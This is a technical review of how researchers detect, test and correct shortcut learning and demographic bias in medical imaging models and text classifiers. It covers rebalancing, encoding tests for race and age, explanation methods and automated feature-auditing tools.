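Rebalancing alone produced most of the improvement. For the X-rays, any further gain from the more complicated methods was within the variation between training runs, but for the eye scans they helped noticeably. Splitting by mutual information worked well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with three for distance correlation with rebalancing. The benefits were generally smaller when the link in the training data was weaker.

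The researchers tested the eye-scan models on images without the shortcut, and the last column shows that removing it did almost no harm. But the untreated model also scored 0.99 on those images. A developer who tested only on clean scans would have found no problem, although the model's AUC fell to 0.74 when the link was reversed. No equivalent check exists for the X-rays, because every patient has a sex. The closest alternative was a test set in which sex was unrelated to fluid, where the untreated model had an AUC of 0.79 and the model trained with rebalancing had an AUC of 0.88.

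These methods also require the developer to know the shortcut and label it in the training images. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) reduces this work by training a "teacher" model on a small, curated set of images without the shortcut. A second model then trains on the full, flawed dataset while learning to match the teacher's predictions at intermediate layers. In many cases, the second model performed about as well as one trained entirely on clean data, including on images from other sources. Someone still has to select the clean images, and can exclude only the shortcuts they recognise.

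Müller and Berens warn that removing one shortcut can also lead a model to rely on another, so developers need to repeat the external and matched tests after any correction. Rebalancing cannot help when an image's source fully predicts the diagnosis. In the Spanish COVID-19 dataset, every image from one source was positive and every image from the other was negative, so there were no rare combinations to show the model more often. The developers would have had to collect X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals.

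## Testing whether a model uses age or race in chest X-rays

AI models can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally can't do. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models on three US collections of X-rays, using patients' self-reported race as the label. The AUC was at least 0.91 for each racial group, even on images from hospitals outside the training data.

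The researchers could not find out how the models recognised race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached no more than 0.65. Models still recognised race when all the images came from one machine, or after filtering had made them unrecognisable as X-rays. The explanation may differ for other kinds of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound videos than from X-rays and transferred poorly between hospitals, apparently because they relied on other characteristics associated with race.

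A diagnostic model can learn to encode race without being trained to. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze a model trained only to detect disease, so that its internal representation could not change. They then replaced its final layer and trained the new one to predict race. The AUC ranged from 0.80 for Asian patients to 0.86 for Black patients.

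This test shows that the model encodes race, but not whether it uses race in its diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues suggested that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups, but they inferred this from earlier reports of racial disparities and did not test it. Whether a model uses race matters because a doctor could not spot the problem by looking at the image. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a model encoded more information about age, sex and race than three experienced radiologists could read from the same 480 X-rays.

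### Why encoding is weak evidence

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) repeated the frozen-model test on networks that could not have learned to use race in a diagnosis. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and another had random settings and no training. The table gives the AUC for predicting race in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford.

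| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The first three networks are almost indistinguishable. Most networks preserve some information about race because it is present in the image, and the new final layer learns to extract it. The original final layer may give that information no weight, so a positive result is not enough to show that the model uses race. If the test found no trace of race, the model's final layer could hardly be using it.

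Glocker and colleagues also found that their model detected 77% of cases of fluid around the lungs in White patients and 71% in Black patients, a disparity they could not fully explain. The model also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients, so part of the difference came from using the same cut-off for everyone. The gap in detection remained after they resampled the test images to even out age and disease rates between the groups. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, although their methods could have missed a weak effect.

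### How shortcut testing works

Counterfactual pairs are nearly impossible to make for age. In shortcut testing, Brown and colleagues instead change how much information about age a model carries, and check whether its unfairness changes as well. Their main example was a model that detects fluid around the lungs. The steps were as follows:

1. Build a model with shared layers, which turn the X-ray into an internal representation, and an output that predicts the disease.
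2. Add a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same representation.
3. Multiply the gradient from the age output by a chosen number before it reaches the shared layers. A gradient is the set of adjustments that would reduce an output's errors. A positive number makes the shared layers encode more about age, zero leaves the ordinary model, and a negative number pushes them to make age harder to predict.
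4. Train the model with 25 different numbers, five times each, to produce 125 models.
5. Freeze each model, train a new layer to predict age, and record its average error in years.
6. Measure each model's unfairness and calculate how closely it follows age encoding across all the models, leaving out those with an AUC below 0.8 for the disease.

The age error had a lower limit of 6.4 years, the average error of a model trained only to predict age, and an upper limit of 13.6 years, the error from guessing the average age for everyone. The ordinary disease model's error was 11.9 years, so the model encoded a little information about age.

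If a model uses age in a way that makes it unfair, it should become more unfair as it encodes more information about age, and less unfair as it encodes less. If the model encodes age but that information is irrelevant to the diagnosis, changing how much it encodes should have no systematic effect on its unfairness.

### Measuring unfairness across ages

The researchers used a measure called separation, which compares error rates across ages. A model can satisfy it while diagnosing more disease in older people, provided that it is equally reliable at every age. For each model, they fitted one curve to patients with the disease and another to patients without it:

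- log-odds of a positive result, with disease = a₁ + b₁ × age
- log-odds of a positive result, without disease = a₀ + b₀ × age
- separation = (|b₁| + |b₀|) ÷ 2

The first curve shows how the detection rate changes with age, and the second does the same for the false alarm rate. A separation of zero means neither rate consistently rises or falls with age. Over ten years, the odds change by a factor of e^(10 × separation), so a separation of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade, and 0.02 means about 22%. The ordinary X-ray models fell within this range, which Brown and colleagues thought users would probably find unacceptable.

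Averaging the two trends into one number avoids dividing patients into arbitrary age bands. But the measure can miss a model that fails equally often in the youngest and oldest patients, because these failures may cancel out when the curve is fitted.

### What the test found

The researchers also created two altered datasets to check that the method worked. In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older on average than patients without it. For the biased version, they removed many older patients without fluid and younger patients with it, which widened the gap to 11.2 years. For the balanced version, they roughly matched the ages of the two groups. A sound test should find a strong shortcut in the biased data and none in the balanced data.

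| Task and data | Attribute | Correlation | Shortcut detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | Age | −0.224 (p = 0.016) | Yes |
| Fluid, biased data | Age | −0.668 (p < 0.001) | Yes |
| Fluid, balanced data | Age | 0.116 (p = 0.22) | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.469 (p < 0.001) | Yes |
| Acne | Age | −0.177 (p = 0.07) | No |

A negative correlation indicates a shortcut for age and a positive correlation indicates one for race, because the researchers measured encoding differently in each case. They measured age encoding by prediction error, which falls as a model encodes more about age, and race encoding by the AUC of the race predictor, which rises as a model encodes more about race.

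The biased data also raised the average AUC for detecting fluid from 0.882 to 0.901, because age had become more informative, but made the models much less fair. Balancing the data made them fairer and left the AUC at 0.883.

Brown and colleagues studied race using models that detected an enlarged heart in CheXpert images of Black and White patients. They treated race as a social category that should not affect this diagnosis. Some versions of the model were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

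The acne model's unfairness did not clearly vary with how strongly it encoded age, even though the model had all the obvious signs of a shortcut. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than those without it, the model encoded age strongly, and its separation of 0.058 to 0.076 was worse than that of the deliberately biased X-ray models. The model may instead be unfair because acne looks different in older patients or because their labels are less reliable. In either case, better data would probably help more than removing age information.

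This negative result is not very secure. The acne correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. With 150 usable models, the same correlation would have had a p-value of about 0.03 and counted as a detection.

### Similar encoding, very different fairness

Brown and colleagues' most important comparison is between models trained on the two altered datasets that encoded age about equally well, with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The 24 trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, a 1.6% difference in performance per decade of life. The 43 trained on biased data averaged 0.0384, or 47% per decade.

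These percentages refer to odds. For example, suppose a model detects 80% of cases in 60-year-olds, and its detection rate falls in younger patients at the average rate for its group. With a separation of 0.0384, it would detect about 73% at age 50 and 65% at age 40. With a separation of 0.0016, it would still detect more than 79% at age 40. An auditor who measured only age encoding could not distinguish the two models.

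In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared many models trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. For several combinations of disease and demographic attribute, models that encoded the attribute more strongly also had larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82. Models that encoded the attribute less were often fairer at new hospitals too.

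These results are compatible with those of Brown and colleagues. Encoding can help rank models trained for the same task on the same data, but no level of encoding is safe or harmful in general. The correlations don't prove that encoding caused the gaps, since a training setting could increase both.

Yang and colleagues found that fairness often did not transfer to new sites. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the models that were fairer on the Boston data tended to be less fair elsewhere. A provider would therefore have to measure fairness again at each new site, even if it had removed a shortcut at the first.

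### Removing the attribute

A more direct way to test whether a model uses an attribute is to remove it from the model's representation and see whether diagnosis gets worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 attributes in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR and six frozen models. They subtracted the part of the representation that a linear formula could predict from the attribute, retrained the final classifier for each of ten findings, and measured how much AUC fell.

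Sex was the easiest attribute to detect, with an encoding AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Race had an encoding AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to detect, with an encoding AUC of 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop in diagnostic AUC, 0.018. The models depended most on attributes that were strongly associated with the findings in the hospital's records, so the researchers suggest using these associations to decide which attributes to examine first.

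Removing race also barely changed the performance gap between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. This gap is the difference between the model's best and worst performance across four groups, so chance accounts for some of it where groups are small. But the result is further evidence that a model can perform unequally across racial groups without relying much on race.

The method detects only linear use. After the removal, a more flexible classifier could still identify race with an AUC of 0.91, so a model with a more complex final stage might use it. The result is compatible with the race shortcut that Brown and colleagues found, because they retrained the shared layers for one diagnosis, whereas Kim and colleagues averaged the effect over ten findings in frozen models.

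Reducing how much a model encodes race may make its diagnoses less accurate without narrowing the racial gap. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment that blacked out everything except the lungs. On images from another hospital, this lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.566, but it also lowered the diagnostic AUC from 0.742 to 0.696. The average racial gap in diagnosis stayed at about 0.08. Cropping the images around the lungs worked better, with almost no loss of accuracy and a gap of 0.068.

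### What shortcut testing requires

Testers have to name the attribute in advance and have a label for each patient. Age is usually in the hospital's records, but race may be missing, and European law restricts the use of racial data.

It also requires the training data and enough computing power to train the model many times. A provider may have both, but a hospital that buys the finished product usually has neither. Even for the provider, the result describes a way of training models and does not establish how much any one model relies on age. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) offers a test for finished models that needs no retraining, but the test provides only correlational evidence.

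The 125 models must vary widely in how strongly they encode age, or the correlation will be unreliable. Small groups make the measure of unfairness imprecise, which can hide a real relationship or suggest a false one. A strong correlation shows that unfairness consistently varies with encoding, but it doesn't mean serious harm, because the differences in unfairness may be tiny.

The verdict also depends on how large a performance gain the user counts as "considerable". Suppose removing age information halves a model's separation but lowers its AUC from 0.88 to 0.87. A developer who counts a gain of 0.01 as considerable could defend the use of age, while one who sets the threshold at 0.02 would call it a shortcut. This trade-off arose with the original X-ray data, where models with less age information were slightly fairer but less accurate. A provider should therefore explain its choice of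 threshold in medical terms.

### Combining several detectors

*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods in one free software package. Many need only a model's internal representations, the disease labels and the patients' attributes, so a tester can use them without retraining the model. The researchers compared 13 of the methods on X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, looking for signs of sex, age and race.

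The detectors disagreed in every one of these comparisons. For each attribute, between five and eight of the 13 raised an alarm. These counts overstate the agreement, because three detectors also raised an alarm every time on artificial data with no shortcut. Of the other ten, only two to five raised an alarm.

Requiring detectors to agree reduces false alarms. The researchers tried 12 of the detectors on artificial data and counted a shortcut only if at least seven responded. This rule gave no false alarms but missed the weakest shortcuts. Three of the 12 always responded and four never did, so the decision depended on the other five.

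In the ShortKit-ML tests, linear classifiers usually detected sex but never race, while a method that looks for clusters of patients detected both. Cajas and colleagues conclude that models encode race in a more complicated way than sex, and that an audit using only linear classifiers could miss it. However, Kim and colleagues predicted race from MIMIC-CXR representations using linear classifiers, with an average AUC of 0.83. The smaller samples, broader racial categories or fixed alarm thresholds in the ShortKit-ML tests may explain the difference. The thresholds did hide some detail, since age and race produced the same pattern of alarms in every model.

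The package is most useful for screening. It can help a provider choose which attributes to investigate and recognise detectors that raise false alarms. But most of its methods test only whether a model encodes an attribute. Even if all 13 detectors agreed that a model encoded race, the provider would still have to alter that information and check whether the diagnoses or their errors changed.

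## Whether explanation methods reveal a shortcut nobody has named

Most of the tests so far require the tester to suspect a particular factor in advance, such as the scanner, age or race. A hospital that buys a finished X-ray model may not know what to suspect. Explanation methods seem to avoid this problem, because they are supposed to show what a trained model relies on. A radiologist who saw that a model was using a label in the corner of the image would know something was wrong, even if they hadn't thought of the label beforehand.

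### Three kinds of explanation

Attribution methods score each pixel by its influence on the output and display the scores as a heat map. The simplest method calculates how much the output would change if a given pixel became slightly lighter or darker.

A concept test checks whether something the tester has named affects the model's output. To test for a hospital tag, the tester collects images with and without tags and trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using the model's internal representation of each image. The classifier gives a "tag direction" in the representation. If a small step in that direction raises the model's score for "diseased", the model is sensitive to tags.

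Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced the model's answer for a particular image. For each example, it estimates how much the error on that image would change if developers retrained the model without that example. If the top examples have little in common except a tag, the model may be relying on the tag.

### An experiment with planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested all three kinds on models whose faults they had created. The models sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked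 children who had not reached puberty.

They then checked that each model had learned the shortcut, using a measure they call the spurious score:

spurious score = share of images that move into the marked class when the signal is added

The calculation uses only images that lack the signal and that the model had put in another class. If the model put 200 untagged X-rays in other classes, and pasting in the tag moved 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

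This gave them faulty and sound models to compare. For the heat maps, they used a standard index of how alike two pictures look, in which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They made three comparisons:

- **Known signal:** the faulty model's map of a marked image against an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Unknown signal:** the faulty model's map of an unmarked image against the sound model's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because the fault leaves no visible trace.
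- **False alarm:** the sound model's map of a marked image against the faulty model's. A high score is bad, because the map looks much the same whether or not the model uses the signal.

The table shows the results for hand X-rays. Each cell gives the range for three gradient-based methods, followed by the figure for guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network.

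| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.19–0.21; 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.24–0.29; 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 | 0.47–0.49; 0.51 |

A tester who knew about the tag and looked at tagged images would probably have seen it highlighted. The blur went almost undetected even when the tester knew about it. A heat map can highlight a place in an image, but it has no obvious way to show that a whole background is too smooth.

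The false alarms are a serious problem because a tester who sees the tag highlighted cannot conclude that the model is using it. On tagged hand X-rays, maps for sound models also resembled the ideal map of the tag, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the simplest method matched the tag slightly better for sound models (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). Guided backpropagation looks best at finding the tag but also raises the most false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that maps of this type do not depend on the network's later layers, which would explain both results.

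The scores for unknown signals are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak, so the two models' maps differed on untagged images. But two sound models might also produce different maps, and the tester could not tell from a difference that a tag was responsible. A hospital would also not have a sound copy of the model for comparison.

Concept tests raised fewer false alarms. They detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them by name, but were less reliable at detecting the blur. Tests of only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, showed no significant difference between faulty and sound models.

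Training-point ranking could be misleading. A common check is whether the most influential training examples belong to the same class as the image. If they do, this suggests that the model has learned what the class looks like. The faulty models did better on this check than the sound ones. Every tagged training image was in the same class, so a model that matched tags would also appear to match classes.

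### Whether people noticed the fault

The researchers also asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed model, using one kind of explanation or only the model's predictions. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

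| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and a concept test rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept tests helped somewhat, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who is unsure about a model may still approve it. Among participants given heat maps, the warning changed neither median rating, so it did not make them better at recognising the faulty model.

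Radiologists examining X-rays might do better than these participants did with dogs, because they know where the disease should appear, but that knowledge would not help them with a shortcut they can't see.

### Why knowing the shortcut changed the result

Each method requires the tester to make a choice that depends on the shortcut. With heat maps, the tester has to look at an image that contains the signal and request the map for the class linked to it. Concept tests cover only the concepts the tester supplies. Ranking training points exposes the tag only if the tester starts from a tagged image and notices that the top-ranked examples have tags too.

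How much this choice matters depends on how common the shortcut is. If 2% of images have a tag, a tester who looks at 20 random heat maps has a 67% chance of seeing no tagged image (0.98 to the power of 20). If half of the images have one, the tester will almost certainly see it. The "unknown signal" comparison assumes that the tester sees no marked images, so it may be too pessimistic about common, visible shortcuts. Heat maps helped DeGrave and colleagues find the side markers in COVID-19 X-rays, although they already expected the image sources to differ.

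The explanations were most reliable when the tester could already name the shortcut, but that tester often has a better option, which is to paste the tag into 200 images and count how many answers change. This directly measures whether the model uses the tag, and it is how Adebayo and colleagues established which of their models were faulty.

### The reply that the information is there

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They also criticise the similarity measures. In a simple test with artificial explanations, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known signal, close to the 1.000 for perfect maps. A measure that barely distinguishes the two is a poor basis for judging explanation methods. This criticism does not affect the study with 200 people, which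 did not use the similarity measures.

Their alternative replaces the human judge with a classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell faulty models from sound ones, and tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

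On one set of images, heat maps scored 0.72 to 0.83, influential training examples 0.80 to 0.89, and concepts 0.71 to 0.74. On the other set, heat maps scored at least 0.987. The classifier was almost as accurate on heat maps of images that didn't contain the signal and came from unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of a fault in those heat maps.

This refutes the strongest version of the objection, that explanations contain no trace of a shortcut unless the tester looks at the right image. But it does not solve the hospital's problem, because training the classifier required someone to plant the signal in 70 models and label them as faulty. The people who built the detector therefore knew the signal, even though the human observer did not. A more convincing experiment would train the classifier on squares and stripes and test it on a kind of shortcut that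 was not in its training data. Even then, results from simple shapes might not carry over to X-rays.

### Comparing heat maps across a whole data set

More recent methods look for patterns over many images instead of asking a person to inspect them one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes one called OSCAR. The tester trains two other models to compare with the audited one. To investigate sex as a shortcut for fluid around the lungs, the procedure is:

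1. Train a reference model to detect fluid, using data in which fluid is equally common in men and women.
2. Train another model to predict the patient's sex.
3. Make heat maps from all three models for every test image, and divide the maps into regions.
4. Rank the regions of each map by importance, and take each region's median rank across the images.
5. Remove from the audited model's ranking, and from the sex model's, whatever the reference model's ranking can predict. Then correlate what remains.

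A high correlation means that the audited model gives more weight than the reference does to the regions that reveal sex. Using a reference should also reduce false alarms, because a region that is highlighted in every model's map largely cancels out.

The researchers tested OSCAR on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces, using models they had trained on heavily skewed data. In the X-ray data, each of the two rare combinations of sex and diagnosis had only 25 of the 10,000 training images. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97 across all three types of image. As the researchers added more images of the rare combinations, the correlation for X-rays fell towards zero and accuracy in the worst group rose. In one of the two X-ray models, the encoding of sex hardly changed, with an AUC of 0.924 on the most skewed data and 0.909 on balanced data. OSCAR was therefore a closer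 measure of how much the model used sex than the encoding was.

The method still requires the tester to name the attribute, label it in every image and collect enough balanced data for the reference model. The images must also line up, so that the same region shows roughly the same part of the body. The tester doesn't need to know where in the image the attribute appears.

Averaging over all the images can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the same comparison separately for each image. This gives two maps per image, one of the regions the audited model shares with the attribute model and one of the regions it shares with the reference. An algorithm then sorts the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns.

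In the chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns centred on the shadow of the breast or on areas below the lungs, while the task patterns centred on the lungs. The model also did badly on images with certain patterns. In one hair-colour model, the ten photographs most typical of one pattern were mostly of blond men, and the model got nine of the ten wrong. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate from half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained considerably more than a fifth of the errors, so an auditor with limited time could start there.

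The evidence that these regions cause the errors is weaker. Covering the main task regions usually reduced accuracy more than covering random ones. Covering the shortcut regions often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but the gap between the best and worst groups sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened. The method also starts from a known attribute. It can reveal that a particular model identifies sex from the breast shadow, but it would not reveal reliance on a hospital tag if the tester had checked only for sex.

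### Working backwards from mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require the tester to name an attribute. It takes the images that a finished model assigns to one class, cuts them into patches and splits the model's internal responses to them into about ten recurring components, or concepts. One concept might correspond to feathers and another to the sea.

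The method then examines the model's mistakes. For each one, it calculates a small change to the internal representation that would push the model towards the right answer, and checks which concepts this change switches on or off. If a model relies on sea backgrounds to recognise water birds, a water bird photographed on land lacks the sea, so the correction adds it. A land bird photographed at sea has it, so the correction takes it away. Each concept receives a bias score:

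bias score = ½ × (net share of missed cases where the correction adds the concept + net share of false positives where it removes the concept)

If the correction added "sea" in 70% of the missed water birds and removed it in 60% of the land birds misclassified as water birds, the score would be 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat any score above 0.55 as a likely shortcut, because concepts scoring above that consisted mainly of background in a test where they knew the answer.

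Switching off the high-scoring concepts raised worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 45.9% to 63.8%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen concepts lowered it to 43.7%. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known shortcut was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The concepts switched off in this task correlated only weakly with gender and seemed to represent the shape and length of the hair. The method may therefore have found a shortcut other than the one labelled in the data set, which would be useful to an auditor who does not know which shortcut to look for.

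This method comes closer than the others to finding a shortcut nobody has named, but it requires access to the model's internal representation, correct labels for the task and enough mistakes. In the invented hospital, a random test set of 200 would contain only about 20 mistakes. If scanner and disease matched perfectly, it would contain none, and the hospital would have to look elsewhere for cases that break the pattern.

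The method also assumes that the real evidence is present in the cases the model misses. This is reasonable for birds, since a photograph of a water bird always contains one. But the signs of early lung disease may be so faint that the correction adds genuine signs of disease, which would then receive a high bias score. A radiologist would still have to look at the patches behind each concept and decide whether they were relevant.

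### Which methods hold up when data are scarce

Researchers often develop these methods on thousands of images with many exceptions to the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tried several on much smaller sets. Most had 800 training images, with only eight in each of the rarest combinations of class and shortcut. The images were of artificial squares, faces, tissue samples from two hospitals and ovarian follicles. All the collections except the follicles came in two versions, one with a single rare group and one with two, for nine versions in total.

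To detect the shortcut, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, an older method that groups similar heat maps so that a person can inspect each group for a suspicious strategy. In four of the nine versions, it did not separate images with the shortcut from those without it well enough to be usable. Some of the successes required extensive adjustment by researchers who already knew what the shortcut was, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge could have repeated them.

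Most of the study compares ways of correcting a model. DFR retrains the final layer on equal numbers of examples from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the internal representation, while RR-ClArC penalises the model for being sensitive to that direction. CFKD edits each image just enough to change the model's answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. The table shows the average accuracy across the four groups, in per cent, for five of the nine versions. All the methods except CFKD had the true group labels.

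| Images | No correction | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Smiling faces, two rare groups | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Tissue, two rare groups | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, one rare group | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

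CFKD came first in six of the nine versions and second in two more, but it did not help on the tissue images with one rare group. DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight. P-ClArC was the only explanation-based method that helped in every version, but its gains were often small.

CFKD also doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut. An expert who sees that an edit changed the model's answer but not the disease has found a fault, whatever the edit altered. However, the study replaced the human expert with a model trained on balanced data, which a hospital in this position would not have. Sidney Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a test by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

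Scarce data also make any correction hard to check. The uncorrected model for squares with two rare groups was right on 97.5% of the validation images, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, but on only 51.1% of a balanced test set. The validation set had only two images from each rare group, so the measured accuracy for either group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

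## Finding and confirming shortcuts in text classifiers and language models

Unidentified shortcuts are easier to search for in text than in images. A computer can easily check every document for the word "never", whereas it is hard to specify what a suspicious image background looks like. A language model can also suggest hundreds of text features to check. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model to suggest features and then checks documents for them. The program then edits each suspicious feature out of some texts to test whether a classifier's answers depend on it.

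### How UNMASK narrows the list

The main experiment used MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers already knew that negations such as "not" are unusually common in the contradictions and that pairs sharing many words are more often implications, so they could check whether the program found these two shortcuts.

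GPT-4o read small batches from a sample of 5,000 pairs, without their labels. It proposed 625 features, each with a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any pair. The program then repaired or discarded faulty code and merged duplicates, which left 172 features.

The program then kept the features that predict a label, requiring an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking. For example, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the second sentence contained a negation as when it did not. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked the remaining features and kept only the top ten, so the data may contain more shortcuts.

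The next stage screens for reliance. When a feature and the correct label agree, a classifier that uses the shortcut gives the same answer as one that doesn't. The screening therefore uses only examples where they disagree. For a feature associated with label y, it compares two rates:

- r(present) = P(classifier answers y | feature present, correct answer is not y)
- r(absent) = P(classifier answers y | feature absent, correct answer is not y)

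Suppose 400 pairs contain a negation but are not contradictions, and the classifier wrongly calls 60 of them contradictions (15%). Among 1,600 other non-contradictions, which have no negation, it makes the same mistake 80 times (5%). The overall rate is 140 in 2,000, or 7%, so the test statistic is:

z = (0.15 − 0.05) ÷ √(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/400 + 1/1,600)) ≈ 7.0

A feature passes at the 1% significance level if z is above 2.33, so this one passes easily. But the screening can't show that the negation causes the mistakes, because sentences with negations may also be longer or harder to understand.

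### What the edits confirmed

To test for causation, GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove a feature while keeping the correct answer the same. The feature's own code checked that it was gone. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, then worked out the correct answer to the edited pair without knowing what it was supposed to be. For each accepted edit, the researchers calculated:

Δp = P(y | edited text) − P(y | original text)

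A feature counted as a confirmed shortcut if the classifier's probability for y fell by more than three percentage points on average and the fall was significant at the 1% level. The tests covered two small language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019).

| Texts | Classifier | Features tested by editing | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
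| Online comments, toxic or not | BERT | 10 | 10 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | 8 | 0 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | BERT | 5 | 0 |

On the sentence pairs, the program found both known shortcuts again. Removing shared words lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negations lowered the probability of "contradicts" by about 8 points. All ten features had passed the screening on both classifiers, so only the editing showed which features each classifier depended on. RoBERTa did not measurably depend on three of the features that BERT used, a difference that an audit of the data alone could not have found because both were trained on the same data.

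The feature most strongly associated with a label, with an odds ratio of 10, was "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second. Tests did not confirm it as a shortcut on either classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava cite this as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses the feature. That is true in general, but this example is weak evidence for it. Removing the feature lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negations did, but the researchers had only 27 usable pairs, compared with 421 for negations. They calculated that a test this small had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw.

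On the comments, seven of the ten features concerned religion, race, sexual orientation or related social issues. The program found six of the eight identity groups labelled by the collection's creators, without using those labels, but missed men and women. Finding groups without labels could help a provider that has little sensitive data. The researchers also used the confirmed features to define the groups for DFR retraining, which raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers had achieved with hand-labelled groups.

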